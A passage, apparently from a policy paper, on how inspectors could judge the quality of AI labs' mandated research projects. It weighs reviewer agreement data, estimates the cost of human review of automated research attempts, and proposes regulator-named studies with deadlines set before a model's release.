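An inspector could refuse credit for trivial projects, and *TASTE* gives this idea some support. Agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and to about 80 percent when one proposal also scored at least two points higher. So reviewers could probably reject clearly poor work, but they could not reliably rank projects of similar quality. The study tested judgements of proposals, and finished research may be easier to assess.

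Having people review everything would be impractical, and AI reviewers can't yet take over. Four researchers each spent about ten minutes on a proposal, so reviewing all 1,601 automated attempts the same way would take more than 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $160,000, while running the agents for the full 48 hours on all ten failures would cost less than $10,000. Reviewing the 30 sampled projects in a compute report would take only about 20 hours.

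A regulator could also name a few important problems itself, as the FDA does when it specifies a study, and reserve part of the required compute for them. In Europe, companies were 89 percent less likely to complete studies planned for after a medicine's approval than those planned for before it, which suggests setting the deadline before the product goes on sale. For AI, a lab might have to finish a named study of its current model before releasing the next one.
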